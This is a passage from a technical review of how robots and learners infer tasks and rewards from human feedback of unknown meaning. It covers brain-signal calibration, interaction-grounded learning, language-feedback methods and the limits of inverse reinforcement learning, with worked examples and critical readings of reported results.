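In simulations, this planner found the first task faster than one that considered only disagreement about the task. A robot that always pursued the most likely task rarely succeeded. It mostly took actions it already considered correct, so it probably saw few examples of blame. Random moves did fairly well because wandering around an open grid produces both kinds of evidence. Grizou and colleagues expect planning to matter more in a complicated maze.

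### Twenty-five goals and a scalp full of electrodes

The main tests used a 5-by-5 grid in which any square could be the goal. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and it received one signal after each action.

The researchers first generated artificial signals from two bell curves. They measured the quality of a dataset by the accuracy a classifier would reach if it had the true labels. When that accuracy was below 60%, the learner couldn't identify a task with confidence in 500 steps. When it was above 90%, the learner completed more than 30 tasks on average in the same time. Quality mattered much more than whether each signal had 2 numbers or 30. The first task the learner settled on was wrong only nine times in all the artificial-data experiments.

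They then used recordings from an earlier electroencephalography (EEG) study, which measured brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Participants had watched a device move on a screen and silently judged each movement. An unexpected mistake produces a characteristic brain response called an error-related potential. Decoders could already recognise this response about 80% of the time, but only after each person had spent 30 to 40 minutes in a calibration session, judging movements without controlling anything.

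Grizou and colleagues compared their self-calibrating method with decoders calibrated on 200, 300 or 400 labelled examples. In one run with recordings of 80% quality, their method identified its first goal at step 85 and its second at step 134, while the 400-example decoder was still collecting calibration examples. With the best recordings, their method reached about 20 goals in 500 steps.

The researchers' method also made fewer mistakes. The first goal it reached was always correct, whatever the quality of the recordings. The calibrated systems got their first goal right 73% to 76% of the time with the best recordings, and 50% of the time or less with the worst. But the researchers froze those systems' decoders after calibration, while their own method kept learning. A system that calibrated briefly and then kept updating would have been a fairer comparison, and might have done better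 than either.

### Live brain control

Recorded signals can't show how people react to a machine that is still guessing. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues therefore also ran a live study of brain–computer interface (BCI) control, reported in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (2014). Four people each guided an agent to five targets on the grid by judging its moves, which came every three seconds. An earlier version of the algorithm, which measured the overlap between the two bell curves directly, found the right target in all 20 runs. It took an average of 85 steps, or a little over four minutes, with a range of 47 to 157 steps.

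A larger study was less flattering. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, had eight people steer a cursor for 500 steps, with a new target each time the cursor reached one. The researchers then simulated an ordinary calibrated system on the same people's signals, counting the calibration steps as part of the 500:

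| Average per person | Self-calibrating, live | Calibrated, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the first target | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Wrong targets | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Of the targets that the self-calibrating system reached, 18% were wrong, compared with about 2% for the calibrated one. The self-calibrating system reached more correct targets almost entirely because it skipped calibration, which took 202 steps on average. Once calibrated, the other system reached a correct target about every 75 steps, close to the self-calibrating system's rate of one every 73. Skipping calibration looks worthwhile for a short session or for a person who tires easily, but for someone steering a wheelchair all day, the mistakes would probably matter more than saving ten minutes at the start.

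Iturrate and colleagues suggest several reasons for the wrong targets. The decoder is still unstable during the first few tasks, and the cursor may confuse people when it moves to gather information instead of approaching the target. The system also made more attempts, so it had more chances to fail.

A wrong target also adds errors to the decoder's training labels, because the system relabels past signals as if that target were correct. Still, more than 90% of the final labels were correct for every participant, perhaps because neighbouring squares imply nearly the same labels. For five of the eight participants, a decoder trained on these labels was about as accurate as one trained on the true labels. For the other three, accuracy fell by an average of 8.4 percentage points, and Iturrate and colleagues think a few minutes of ordinary calibration might have helped them.

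### When the list of tasks is wrong

The method needs a finite list of tasks that contains the true one, and this list can easily become too long. If ten kinds of kitchen item can each go in one of three places, there are 59,049 possible tasks, and the learner has to train a classifier for each.

A list that omits the true task is more dangerous. Suppose the user of the T-shaped corridor wants the robot to go to the foot of the trunk, but the list still contains only the two ends of the bar. The user says "dog" when the robot moves down the trunk, and again when it moves from the left arm back towards the junction. Both moves would be wrong if the goal were the left end, so the signals in the trunk and the left arm fit that goal perfectly, with "dog" meaning "incorrect". If the robot has practised mostly in those two parts of the corridor, it will head for the left end and interpret each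 "cat" along the way as praise.

Exploring the right arm would spoil this fit. But the learner only compares tasks with one another, so it picks the best-fitting task even when all of them fit badly, and it cannot conclude that none is correct.

Even a complete list of tasks can contain two that are mirror images. In a straight corridor with a goal at either end, every move that is right for one goal is wrong for the other, so the learner can never tell the two goals apart. *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* proposes adding a "stop" action that is correct only at the goal. Stopping halfway along the corridor is wrong for both goals, so the feedback on that action reveals the code, as it does in the trunk of the T.

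In *IFTT-PIN* (2022), a user enters a PIN with two buttons, after privately deciding which button stands for which of two colours. The screen divides the digits between the colours, and the user presses the button for the colour of the next digit in the PIN. Over several rounds, the system works out both the PIN and which button stands for which colour. If 3 and 7 always had different colours, a person entering 3 with the left button for yellow would press the same buttons as a person entering 7 with the left button for grey. To distinguish these two cases, the system has to include some rounds in which 3 and 7 share a colour.

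The paper proposes such private codes as a defence against people who look over the user's shoulder. The codes may protect against a casual glance, but someone who films both the screen and the buttons has all the information the system has.

Iturrate and colleagues also used the fact that brain signals following an error have higher power on average than those following a correct move. They multiplied each task's score by the ratio of the average power of the signals it labels "incorrect" to that of the signals it labels "correct", which favours the right reading when two opposite readings fit equally well. A family might know something similar about voices, such as that people shout more often when something goes wrong, but this would be true only of some families.

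### When the code or the kind of signal changes

The second assumption is that the code stays the same. If the user in the T-shaped corridor swaps "dog" and "cat" halfway through, each word follows correct and incorrect moves about equally often, so the code looks random even when the learner assumes the true goal.

Real changes are usually less drastic. Brain signals vary with the task, the length of the session and how often the machine makes mistakes, and people may change how they speak to a robot that doesn't seem to understand them. To test a sudden change, Grizou and colleagues switched from recordings of one task to recordings of another after 400 steps. Their learner used only its most recent 250 signals, so signals from the old task gradually dropped out. When the old decoder was still more than 70% accurate on the new signals, the learner recovered and identified more than 20 further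 goals in 400 steps. For larger changes, the researchers suggest starting from scratch may be better.

The person's goal also has to stay fixed, at least until the machine reaches it. Iturrate and colleagues warn that changing goals midway could greatly lengthen the search and leave many signals mislabeled.

The learner and the person must also agree on what kinds of meaning are possible. The learner in these experiments assumes that every signal judges the last action. Suppose the user of the T-shaped corridor gives directions instead, saying one word for "go up" whenever the robot is in the trunk and another for "go left" whenever it is in the bar. The first word then follows both upward and downward moves, and the second follows moves in both directions along the bar. Neither goal yields a sensible code, although the user has been perfectly clear. (Silence causes a similar problem, because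 trainers use it in different ways.)

The method can handle directions if the designers expect them. *Learning from unlabeled interaction frames*, Grizou's doctoral thesis, covers robots that learn from unknown words for "left", "right" and "up" and for "correct" and "incorrect". Robots need more examples when there are more possible meanings, so the brain-control studies used only two meanings.

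### Unknown gestures and a known verdict

A robot does not need a list of tasks if it has another way to find out whether it is doing well. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions*, the teacher uses unexplained gestures to show the robot what to do next. The robot also receives either a programmed reward or "correct" and "wrong" feedback whose meaning it knows.

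The system, TICS, keeps two tables. One scores every action in every state, and the other scores every action for every gesture. When the robot acts, the reward or feedback raises or lowers the action's score in the current state. TICS then changes the action's score for that state's gesture by the same amount. If a parent makes the same gesture for every glass that should go in the dishwasher, the robot learns what the gesture means from a few successes with one glass, and it can then handle glasses it has never put away.

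TICS also stores the gesture the teacher used most often in each state, so the teacher doesn't have to repeat it. To choose an action, it uses whichever table has the larger gap in probability between its best and second-best actions.

The researchers tested TICS with a simulated teacher on two tasks, sorting objects on a table and finding the way through a maze. The table shows the number of steps within which 99% of the successful training sessions had learned the task:

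| Task | Source of evaluation | Without gestures | With gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Feedback | 503 | 103 |
| Maze | Feedback | 393 | 39 |
| Sorting | Reward | 2,476 | 1,298 |
| Maze | Reward | About 25,000 | 3,011 |

With rewards alone, 716 of the 1,000 sorting sessions never reached the most efficient solution. With gestures, they all did.

Gestures helped most when feedback was incomplete. When the teacher gave feedback for only 70% of the possible state-action pairs, 414 of 1,000 maze sessions failed without gestures. With gestures, every session succeeded, 99% of them within 55 steps. In the maze, TICS still learned faster than feedback alone when 30% of the gestures were wrong, but much more slowly when half were wrong.

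A known evaluation prevents the robot from reading the whole code backwards, but the robot can still misread individual gestures. In many parts of the maze, two moves were equally good. If the robot had learned from its reward to go north where the teacher signalled "east", it might conclude that the gesture meant "north". When the teacher gave gestures in only half of the states and the robot learned from reward, gestures made learning slower: 99% of sessions finished within about 67,000 steps, compared with 25,000 without gestures. The problem disappeared in a simpler maze with only one best move in each place, and also when the teacher added "correct" and "wrong" feedback, so the robot could tell which of the two good routes the teacher had in mind.

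TICS therefore needs no list of tasks, but it does need a signal whose meaning is clear from the start, which Grizou and colleagues set out to do without. Given enough time, the robot could learn the task from the evaluation alone, and the gestures mainly speed up that learning. If the grandparent's verdicts are also in an unknown dialect, TICS has no understood signal from which to learn what the gestures mean.

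## Learning from reactions without ever seeing a reward

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner that relies on prior knowledge of a way of behaving that usually fails. It has no list of possible tasks and no signal whose meaning is already known.

In each round, the robot sees a situation *x* (a wine glass, say), takes one of *K* actions (putting the glass in one of ten places) and receives a reaction *y*, which could be a sound, a gesture or a brain recording. The reaction carries information about a reward *r*, which is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was wrong. The robot never observes *r*. Each round is separate, so the robot doesn't have to plan ahead.

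The robot learns a policy π together with a reward decoder ψ(y), which turns each reaction y into a number between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues choose the two to maximize how much the policy's average decoded reward exceeds that of a baseline policy known to be poor, such as choosing at random. The baseline is needed because a decoder that outputs 1 for every reaction would maximize the average decoded reward without the robot learning anything.

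### Why an imperfect decoder still ranks policies correctly

Let V(π) be the share of rounds in which a policy gets things right. Let ψ₁ be the decoder's average output after a right action and ψ₀ its average output after a wrong one. The policy's decoded reward is then

V(π) × ψ₁ + (1 − V(π)) × ψ₀

This step requires the reaction to be conditionally independent of the situation and the action, given whether the action was right. The kinds of sound the grandparent makes after a success can't depend on which item it was or where it went, and the same holds for failures. Otherwise ψ₁ and ψ₀ would vary from policy to policy. If the grandparent cheers for glasses and only grunts approvingly for pans, a robot that gets only the glasses right could have a higher decoded reward than one that gets more items right overall.

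Subtracting the same expression for the baseline gives the central identity:

decoded gain = (V(π) − V(baseline)) × (ψ₁ − ψ₀)

The first factor is the true gain and the second is the decoder's quality. Suppose a decoder averages 0.8 after successes and 0.3 after failures. A policy that is right 70% of the time has a decoded reward of 0.65, and a baseline that is right 10% of the time has 0.35. The decoded gain of 0.30 is half the true gain of 0.6. The decoder halves every policy's gain, so the best policy still has the highest decoded reward.

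### How a bad baseline rules out an inversion

An inverted decoder has a quality of −1. If it is paired with a policy that does worse than the baseline, the score is the product of two negative numbers and is therefore positive, so the robot could mistake failure for success. But a policy's success rate can't fall below 0%, so an inverted pair can never score more than the baseline's success rate.

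The table compares the best score under each reading when the decoder is perfect and the baseline chooses at random:

| Possible places | Right places | Baseline's success rate | Correct reading | Inverted reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With two places the scores tie however much data there is, as with the unlabelled remote control. A baseline that usually picks the wrong place would break the tie, but anyone who knows such a policy can reverse it to get one that usually picks the right place. With ten places, we can know that random choices usually fail without knowing which place is right. Adding the floor as a third option solves the two-place problem here too, as the second row shows.

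The last row is worse than a tie because, if the family is happy with six of the ten places, the robot will settle on the inversion and put everything in the other four. So this method is riskier when more of the choices are acceptable. Starting out skilled won't make the robot misread praise, though, because the baseline is random choice, not the robot's own behaviour.

### Exploring first, then exploiting

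Xie and colleagues' algorithm, E2G, repeats three steps:

1. It takes one random action and stores the situation, action and reaction.
2. It finds the policy and decoder with the largest decoded gain on all the random rounds so far. A random action matches the one a policy would have chosen only once in *K* rounds, so it multiplies the decoded reward of the matching rounds by *K*.
3. It follows this policy for a number of rounds that starts at zero and later grows with the square root of the number of random rounds.

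The learner has to choose purely at random at first because a small sample can favour the inverted pair by luck. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this phase lasts 2K²/η² rounds, where η is the margin by which the correct reading beats the inverted one. With ten places (K = 10) and a perfect decoder, η is 0.8 and the formula gives about 313 rounds. A designer who doesn't know η can instead compare the best pair's score with the cap on inverted scores. For example, if random choices succeed 10% of the time and the best pair scores 0.4, well beyond sampling error, that pair can't be inverted.

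The standard measure of such an algorithm is regret, the total reward it loses over *T* rounds compared with always following the best policy. E2G's regret grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), divided by the quality of the decoder. For learners that see their rewards, regret typically grows in proportion to √T. Ignoring constants, E2G would lose about 10,000 units of reward over a million rounds, and an ordinary learner about 1,000. In both cases the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

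Xie and colleagues first tested the approach on images of handwritten digits. The learner guessed each digit and then saw another image, a handwritten 1 if the guess was right or a 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 random guesses, it classified 82.2% of digits correctly. A learner that saw the reward for each guess reached 85.6%, and one that saw the correct labels reached 90.6%. The first two learners' results varied by about four percentage points between runs, so never seeing the reward made little difference in this test.

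The test was easy, because sorting the replies into two piles by appearance would also have solved it, as Xie and colleagues point out. They prove that such sorting doesn't work in general. For example, there could be ten worlds, numbered 0 to 9. In world 7, the reply to a right guess is a picture of a 7, and the reply to a wrong guess is a picture of one of the other nine digits, chosen at random. Random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so in every world each digit makes up a tenth of the replies, and the replies alone don't show which digit means "right". A learner that also considers its own actions can tell, because in world 7 guessing right every time makes every reply a 7, and no policy can do that for any other digit.

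Real reactions may also be too noisy for the decoder to separate success from failure well. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, train the decoder to satisfy conditional independence directly. They use mutual information *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and minimise

I(reaction; situation and action | decoded reward) − β × I(situation and action; decoded reward)

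The first term is zero when the decoded reward captures all the information the reaction carries about the situation and action. The second discourages decoders whose rewards are unrelated to what the robot did. In simulations with noisy reactions, this objective worked better than the original method. But mutual information stays the same if every decoded 1 becomes a 0 and every 0 a 1, so the objective can't rule out an inverted reward by itself.

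### Reactions that contain the action

Conditional independence fails whenever the reaction includes a trace of the action. If a microphone picks up the grandparent's comment together with the clunk of the dishwasher door, a decoder can learn to treat the clunk as a sign of praise. The robot can then get a high decoded reward by putting everything in the dishwasher.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* gives a numerical version. There are ten situations and ten actions, and the right action has the same number as the situation. The reaction is the action's number after a wrong action and the next number up after a right one. The perfect policy produces all ten reactions equally often, as random choice does, so its decoded gain is zero under every decoder. A robot that always takes action 1 sees reaction 1 in 90% of rounds, compared with 10% under random choice.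 If the decoder treats reaction 1 as praise, this useless policy scores 0.8. (The paper uses a different decoder and reports 0.9, but that calculation credits the robot with a right action every time.)

The paper's remedy is to learn a separate decoder for each action. Among the rounds in which the robot used the dishwasher, the clunk is always there and so explains nothing. The paper assumes that once the action and the reward are fixed, the reaction doesn't depend on the situation. If some feature of the situation then predicts the reaction, it can only be because it predicts whether the dishwasher was right. The method trains one function *f* of the situation and one decoder ψ of the reaction to vary together as strongly as possible. Their covariance is

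ρ(1 − ρ) × (f₁ − f₀) × (ψ₁ − ψ₀)

where ρ is the share of these rounds in which the dishwasher was right, and the subscripts mark averages after right and wrong actions. The covariance is largest when both functions separate right from wrong perfectly, or when both are exactly inverted.

With ten actions, each of the ten decoders can have success and failure swapped, so the learner needs a piece of outside knowledge for each one. The simplest assumption is that no single action is right more than half the time when the robot chooses at random. The algorithm therefore flips any decoder that labels more than half of its rounds as successes. In a family that puts 60% of its items in the dishwasher, this check would flip the dishwasher's decoder even if it was correct. Putting things on the floor helped in the two-place problem but doesn't help here. It is wrong for every item, so nothing about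 the situation predicts the reaction.

The researchers tested the method on 271 classification datasets in which the reaction was the guess and whether it was right. Accuracy averaged 35.7%, compared with 15.7% for the original method and 58.0% for a learner that saw its rewards. The original method did worse than always giving one fixed answer, which scored 25.3%. On the 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples, the new method reached 50.1%, so much of its gap with the learner that saw rewards seems to come from a shortage of data. The new method also decoded which of three digits a person was imagining from simulated brain scans, with 89% accuracy at the lowest noise level and 64% at the highest, while the original method stayed at chance.

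### Reactions that differ from person to person

In a family, a shriek may mean delight from one child and outrage from another. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, allow a reaction's meaning to vary with the situation, which includes the person, but they assume that each person reacts to all successes in the same way and to all failures in the same way, whatever the action.

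The learner can no longer compare one person's reactions with another's, so Maghakian and colleagues have it predict its own action from the reaction. Suppose the robot puts a child's cup in one of ten places at random, only the cupboard is right, and the child shrieks. If shrieks follow success, the cup must be in the cupboard. If they follow failure, it could be in any of the other nine places, each with a probability of 11%. More generally, if f(a) is the chance that action *a* is right and *F* is the sum of these chances over all *K* actions, then

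P(a | reaction) = f(a) / F after a success

P(a | reaction) = (1 − f(a)) / (K − F) after a failure

The learner trains a classifier on random rounds to estimate these probabilities. It counts a reaction as praise if seeing it more than doubles the probability of the action the robot took, in this case from 10% to over 20%. A reaction to a failure can't do this as long as random choices fail more than half the time. With two actions, the method never detects praise, because more than doubling 50% would require a probability above 100%.

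In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, half the users used the good and bad words in the opposite way from the other half. The method separated the two groups of users and the two groups of words.

#### When dislike looks like praise

Online services pose a further problem. Most people ignore most of what they see, so strong dislike is as rare as strong approval and depends just as much on what the service showed. When Maghakian and colleagues first tried the method on data from a real image recommender, it sometimes maximised obviously negative signals. They therefore added a third latent state for indifference and a "definitely negative" signal whose meaning is known in advance. This signal must never follow satisfaction, but it doesn't have to appear every time someone is dissatisfied.

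The recommender served hundreds of millions of people, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing. The table shows how feedback changed compared with a system whose reward formula engineers had designed by hand:

| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | +0.5% | −5.1% | +33.7% |
| Three states | +6.7% | +2.9% | +7.2% |

Only the two-state version changed likes and dislikes by more than chance would explain. Maghakian and colleagues write in their discussion that the method outperforms the hand-designed reward, but these figures show only that it roughly matches that reward. This is still useful because nobody had to design the formula.

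They also simulated news recommendations for readers of five American outlets and used Facebook's "angry" reaction as the definitely negative signal. Rewarding comments, as Facebook once did to encourage meaningful interaction, increased dissatisfaction in three of the five groups. The three-state method served all five groups about equally well. The researchers had to decide themselves which posts each group really liked, based on the posts' overall reactions.

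#### A guarantee, and why it needs a ramp

Maghakian and colleagues gave no regret guarantee. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) give a regret bound of order T^(2/3) in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. They assume that the actions' probabilities of success add up to at most α, where α < K/2, and that the best action succeeds with probability at least θ, where θ > α/(K − α). They also assume that a perfect decoder exists for each person's reactions.

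Their learner counts a reaction as praise only if it raises the probability of the robot's action to at least θ/α. Suppose a cup belongs in the cupboard with probability 0.9 and on the shelf with probability 0.3, and the other eight places are always wrong. Then α can be 1.2, and the threshold is 0.75. Praise after the robot chooses the cupboard gives a probability of exactly 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, so it counts, but praise after the shelf gives only 0.25 and doesn't count. The learner therefore underestimates the shelf's value but gets the cupboard's right, so it still ranks the cupboard first.

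A classifier trained on limited data might estimate a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.75, and a sharp threshold would then count every success with the cupboard as a failure. Zhang and colleagues replace the threshold with a ramp. In this example, the decoded reward rises steadily from 0 at a probability of 0.43 to 1 at 0.75, so an estimate of 0.74 still gives a reward of 0.97. The proof depends on the ramp because it ensures that small errors in the classifier cause only small errors in the reward.

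In their version of the digit test, when the digit was a 4, the learner received a picture of a 5 for a correct guess and a picture of a 3 for a wrong one. When the digit was a 6, a picture of a 5 meant the guess was wrong. The better of their two algorithms reached 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and 89.4% with the threshold. They call the ramp's advantage clear, but the difference is too small to support that with four runs per method and a spread of about four points between runs.

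They also trained a learner's classifier on 10,000 chatbot questions, then had the learner choose among five answers to each of another 10,000. One answer came from a large language model and four from a tiny one. With only written replies as feedback, the learner got better at choosing the large model's answer. A language model wrote these replies after being told to sound satisfied or dissatisfied, which probably made them easier to interpret than the real follow-up messages that gave Liu and colleagues mixed results.

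### One reaction after many steps

Clearing a table takes many steps, and the family may react only at the end. The same four researchers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extend the guarantee to such tasks. The latent reward depends on the final state and the last action. The reaction can depend on the person, the final state and the reward, but not on the route the robot took. The algorithm has three stages:

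1. For each possible final state, the robot learns a policy for getting there, giving itself a reward of 1 whenever it arrives. This needs no human feedback. It then drops the states it can hardly ever reach.
2. It returns to each remaining state many times, takes a random last action and records the reaction. From these records it trains a classifier to predict the action, as in the one-step method.
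3. It converts later reactions into estimated rewards and learns a policy for the whole task.

The regret is of order T^(3/4), compared with T^(2/3) for a single step, because the robot has to spend extra rounds learning to reach each final state. Cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, while the one-step method needs about 1,000 times as many.

#### States where every action draws the same reaction

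Suppose the robot has dropped a wine glass and everyone groans whatever it does next, or the table is already clear and everyone smiles whatever it does next. In both cases the classifier can't infer the last action from the reaction, so it gives each of the ten actions a probability of 10%. The robot can recognise such a state, but it can't tell whether the state is good or bad. It can't rely on what a groan meant in other states either, because the method allows the same reaction to mean different things in different final states.

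The robot still needs to know the value of these states to decide whether to head for them. If the best alternative succeeds 90% of the time, a robot that gives broken glasses a value of 0 will avoid dropping glasses, while one that gives them a value of 1 will drop glasses on purpose. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the designer to supply the value, which they call *c*. They suggest 0 for failures such as a chatbot that can only answer "I don't know". The theory has one *c* for all such states, so it doesn't cover a kitchen with both broken glasses and clear tables.

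It also leaves out states such as one in which seven of ten last actions would please the family. In every final state, either all actions must be equally good or the best one must stand out as clearly as the one-step theory requires.

In a simulated three-step task with five actions, the reaction equaled the true reward in 70% of episodes and its exact opposite in the rest, depending on a visible context. The researchers set *c* to its correct value of 0. After 40,000 episodes, the policy averaged a reward of about 0.70 per episode, close to the maximum of 0.729. In a second test, based on about 3,700 restaurant and movie bookings, the learner picked a clarifying question and then a booking. A language model wrote the wrong options, which either lacked detail or contained errors. The learner's average reward rose to 0.95 out of 1. Neither test shows what happens when the designer sets *c*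 incorrectly.

### Feedback in words

The personalised methods would mistake "Not in the sink!" for praise, even though it is a clearer complaint than a groan. People say it only when the robot puts something in the sink, so the robot's action can be inferred from it with certainty, and these methods treat that certainty as a sign of praise. A learner that understands the words can do much better, because they also identify what was wrong.

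*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* works with hypotheses written as text, such as "glasses go in the dishwasher, except the crystal". The learner knows which actions would be good if a given hypothesis were true. It also has a verifier, which takes an action, a piece of feedback and a hypothesis, and returns 0 if they are consistent and a penalty of up to 1 if they aren't. A 0 doesn't mean the hypothesis is true. The feedback may be noisy, but the true hypothesis must have the lowest average penalty for every action.

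The paper's algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis whose average penalty so far is close to the lowest. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the best action under the most optimistic hypothesis, which either works or produces feedback that helps rule out that hypothesis. Its regret is of order T^(3/4), or √T if the verifier's penalty is a squared error.

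The bound also depends on how much each piece of feedback reveals. Suppose the robot has to find the right sequence of five steps, with ten options for each. The paper's measure of difficulty then grows roughly as follows:

| What the person says after each attempt | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence was right | 100,000 |
| Which step was the first wrong one | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | 5 |
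| The whole correct sequence | 1 |

Interaction-grounded learning extracts only a reward from a reaction, so it would use a detailed explanation only to judge whether an action was good or bad. Using the rest of the explanation requires a verifier, but assuming one exists removes most of the problem that Xie and colleagues set out to solve. A learner with a working verifier already understands what people say, at least well enough to notice contradictions, so it can't infer an inverted reward.

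In practice, a language model has to propose the hypotheses, check them against the feedback and score the actions. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all three, HELiX earned more reward at Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did when asked to reason its way to each move. The guarantee doesn't cover this version, because nobody has shown that a language model checks hypotheses as reliably as the theory requires.

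A misreading can do lasting harm if it makes the learner discard the right answer. A parent who says "not with the good ones" may mean the good glasses or the good plates, and a robot that adopts the wrong rule will stop considering some places that are fine. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) treats each rule the learner extracts from a comment as a proposal. Its algorithm, TRACE, tries several actions that obey the proposed rule and adopts the rule only if no feedback contradicts it. If each try has a 30% chance of contradicting a wrong rule, the rule has about a 3% chance of surviving ten tries.

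Comments still greatly reduce the number of tests needed, because they suggest which rules to test. With comments, the number of tests grows with the number of true rules divided by the chance that a comment reveals a missing one, which is about six for three rules and a 50% chance. Without them, it grows with the number of candidate rules, which might be 200. The proof for the faster version assumes that every extracted rule is true, so the evidence that TRACE can tolerate false rules comes from experiments. On a movie recommendation task, TRACE met the user's requirements 73% of the time after at most 20 suggestions and 86% after at most 60. The best prompting methods reached 42% and 48% with the same feedback.

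TRACE can still learn if it guesses wrongly what a comment asks for, but it has to recognise when a comment is an objection. Suppose a parent says "oh, lovely" each time the robot puts a glass on the top shelf and it falls off. If the robot doesn't recognise this as an objection, ten tries will only confirm the rule that glasses go on the top shelf.

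## Demonstrations that fit several different aims

A robot that only watches a parent clear the table has no praise, blame or comments to misread, but it may still not learn what the parent wants. If the parent always takes the knives away first, the reason could be to keep them from a toddler, or it could be that they are nearest the door. The robot can copy the parent without knowing which reason is right, but it will need to know once the toddler leaves the table or the knives lie somewhere else.

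Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that explains the demonstrations, then uses it to plan in situations that no demonstration covers. Usually many reward functions explain the same demonstrations equally well.

### What unlimited data would leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible when the learner has unlimited data and a correct model of how people's choices depend on the reward. The answer depends on the kind of data:

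| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal (for events that can occur) |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state, from a perfect planner | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices of a noisy planner, who takes better actions exponentially more often | Progress payments, and transfers between chance outcomes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole runs | Progress payments that treat all starting points alike |
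| Bradley–Terry comparisons of clips of any length | None |

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. Suppose the family's reward is 10 for putting a plate in the dishwasher and 0 for everything else, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 while the robot holds a plate and 0 otherwise. The altered reward is 4.5 for picking up a plate, 5 for putting it away and −5 for setting it back on the table. After discounting, picking up a plate and putting it away is worth 9 under both rewards. Picking it up and setting it back down is worth 0, so the robot gains nothing by repeating it. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, in any environment, so ambiguity between these rewards is harmless.

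Shifting reward between chance outcomes is more dangerous. Suppose the parent carries glasses in a stack that falls 10% of the time. The family values a safe trip at 2 and a crash at −10, so carrying the stack is worth 0.8 on average. A reward of 0 for a safe trip and 8 for a crash also averages 0.8. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour in this kitchen, so a robot that learned the wrong one would act correctly there. On a wet floor where half the stacks fall, the robot would value carrying the stack at 4, when it is really worth −4.

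Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes change in the new environment, a reward function can fit the old data perfectly and still give that action any average reward. This result applies when rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the state and the action.

Demonstrations on the wet floor would help separate the two rewards, and so would asking someone to compare a clip of a crash with a clip of a safe trip. People's answers are more informative if they are noisy. Someone who always prefers a safe trip to no trip, and no trip to a crash, reveals how they rank the three outcomes but not how much risk they would accept. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the frequency of each answer also shows how far apart the options' rewards are. That extra information depends on the noise having exactly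 the assumed form.

### Wants and mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the learner knows how the parent's aims turn into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and lapses. A parent who leaves the pans unwashed every night may not care whether they are clean, or may care and keep forgetting.

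Without restrictions on the planner, any reward function can explain any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces that behaviour. Watching the parent in more kitchens doesn't help, because such a planner exists for the behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the parent's behaviour would make the robot's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

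The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and argue that this doesn't work here. Suppose the parent really wants a clean kitchen and plans imperfectly. These explanations fit just as well:

| What the parent wants | How the parent plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every outcome scores 0 | Follows a fixed routine |
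| To do exactly what the parent in fact does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not to do what the parent in fact does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| A dirty kitchen | Makes plans that work against this aim, exactly as the real plans work for a clean one |

The first three explanations add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour itself. The dirty-kitchen explanation reverses two signs in the true explanation, so the two are about the same length, but a robot that acted on it would dirty the kitchen.

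Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that a sensible explanation is probably much longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that it would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, which people and cultures disagree about.

That step is open to challenge, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one. The parent's behaviour comes from the parent's actual aims and habits, so a program that contains these might be the shortest way to generate it. The degenerate explanations, which have to include the behaviour anyway, would then be slightly longer. Similarly, in physics, a "law" that lists every event in history fits all the evidence, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of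 nature.

The comparison with physics is limited because physicists can often settle for good predictions, and every explanation in the table predicts the parent's behaviour perfectly. The robot also needs to separate the parent's aims from their mistakes correctly, and the shortest program for a human mind may not contain such a division. Even if it did, the dirty-kitchen explanation is about as short as the true one, so preferring short explanations would not rule it out.

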